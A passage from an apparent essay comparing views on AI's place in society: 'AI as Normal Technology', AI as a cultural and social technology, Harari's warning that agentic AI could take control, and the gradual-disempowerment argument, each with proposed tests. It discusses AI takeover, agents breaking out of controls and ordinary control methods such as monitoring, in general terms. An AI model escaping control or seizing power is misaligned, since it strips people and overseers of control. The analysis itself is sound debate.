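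"AI as Normal Technology" favours policies that make society more resilient, such as better cybersecurity, over attempts to limit who can have advanced AI. It argues that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies, and a single failure could do more damage. It also argues that companies can control AI with ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

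It would count against their forecast if hospitals and banks let agents make important decisions without human review within a few years, and productivity then jumped. Their confidence in control would look misplaced if well-funded companies used those ordinary methods carefully and agents still kept breaking out. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI count somewhat against them, but they could reply that the company had not yet applied the methods properly.

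### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers want, and a government form reduces a complicated life to a few boxes. A language model similarly summarises a vast amount of human writing and loses some of it.

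This framing raises political questions that the other two tend to miss. When governments introduced standard forms, they made some people's lives easier to administer and others' harder to describe. A benefits system built on a language model might likewise work well for claimants whose problems are common in the model's training data and badly for the rest. Farrell and his co-authors also ask how the gains will be shared between the people who produce culture and the companies that summarise it.

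Their view would be hard to defend if models kept making discoveries in fields where people had written very little, by running their own experiments and learning from the results. Such models would be adding to human knowledge rather than passing it on. Long tasks that AI agents complete by themselves are weaker evidence against the view, because a bureaucracy also does things that none of its clerks planned. Comparing AI to a bureaucracy makes the view hard to refute, but it also weakens the contrast between AI and agents, since economists and courts already treat many organisations as agents.

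### Harari's agents

Harari takes the opposite view. At an event in London on 5 October 2026, he repeated that "AIs are agents, not tools", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He argued that people decide whether to use nuclear energy for cheap electricity or for bombs, whereas AI can make decisions by itself. He doesn't want to stop all AI development, and supports using existing systems in medicine and transport, but he opposes a race to build AI far more intelligent than people.

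Harari expects AI to gain power mainly through institutions. HotNews.ro's *Yuval Noah Harari* gives his example of a bank that refuses someone a loan because of an algorithm's decision that nobody at the bank can explain. In a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, held in August and published in November, he feared that within five to 20 years AI could create financial and government systems too complicated for people to understand. *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, a Romanian report on the conversation, describes how he compared people to cows, whose lives depend on markets they know nothing about.

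Making decisions isn't enough to give AI power, though. The bank chose to follow the algorithm, and a law could require it to give reasons and let a person reverse the decision. Harari also said in London that there is no example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But there are many examples among people, since voters and judges restrain politicians and bankers who may be more intelligent than they are. He could answer that the gap between people and future AI will be much larger, and that those restraints work only as long as judges can understand what the bankers did.

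Harari told *The Economist* that AIs will take control within 10 years, but added that this is not inevitable. If it doesn't happen, he can say that people listened to the warning. It would be fairer to test his claim in countries where AI runs much of the financial system by the mid-2030s. If regulators there can still explain its decisions, and regularly overrule them, he will have been wrong about what happens when people delegate to agents.

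### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without AI seizing it. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need income tax.

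If a government gets €60 of every €100 in revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike threatens most of its income, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI reduces that €60 to €10, the same strike costs the government much less. Some states funded by oil revenue already need little from their citizens, and many of these states give citizens little say.

This argument fits neither framing well. Someone who treats AI as a product might see cheaper services and satisfied customers at every step, and someone looking for disloyal agents might find none. The argument is a more serious version of Leicht's point about cumulative harm, and it suggests that governments should measure how much influence people have as well as how safe each system is.

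Dependence can't be the only source of people's influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers, and that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

The best evidence against them would come from countries where AI had taken over most paid work and wages had become a minor source of tax revenue. If governments there still lost elections, obeyed courts and changed unpopular policies as often as before, people would have kept their power even though governments no longer depended much on their work or taxes. No such country exists yet, but researchers could start with regions where AI replaces many workers early, and check whether local governments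 become less responsive to residents.
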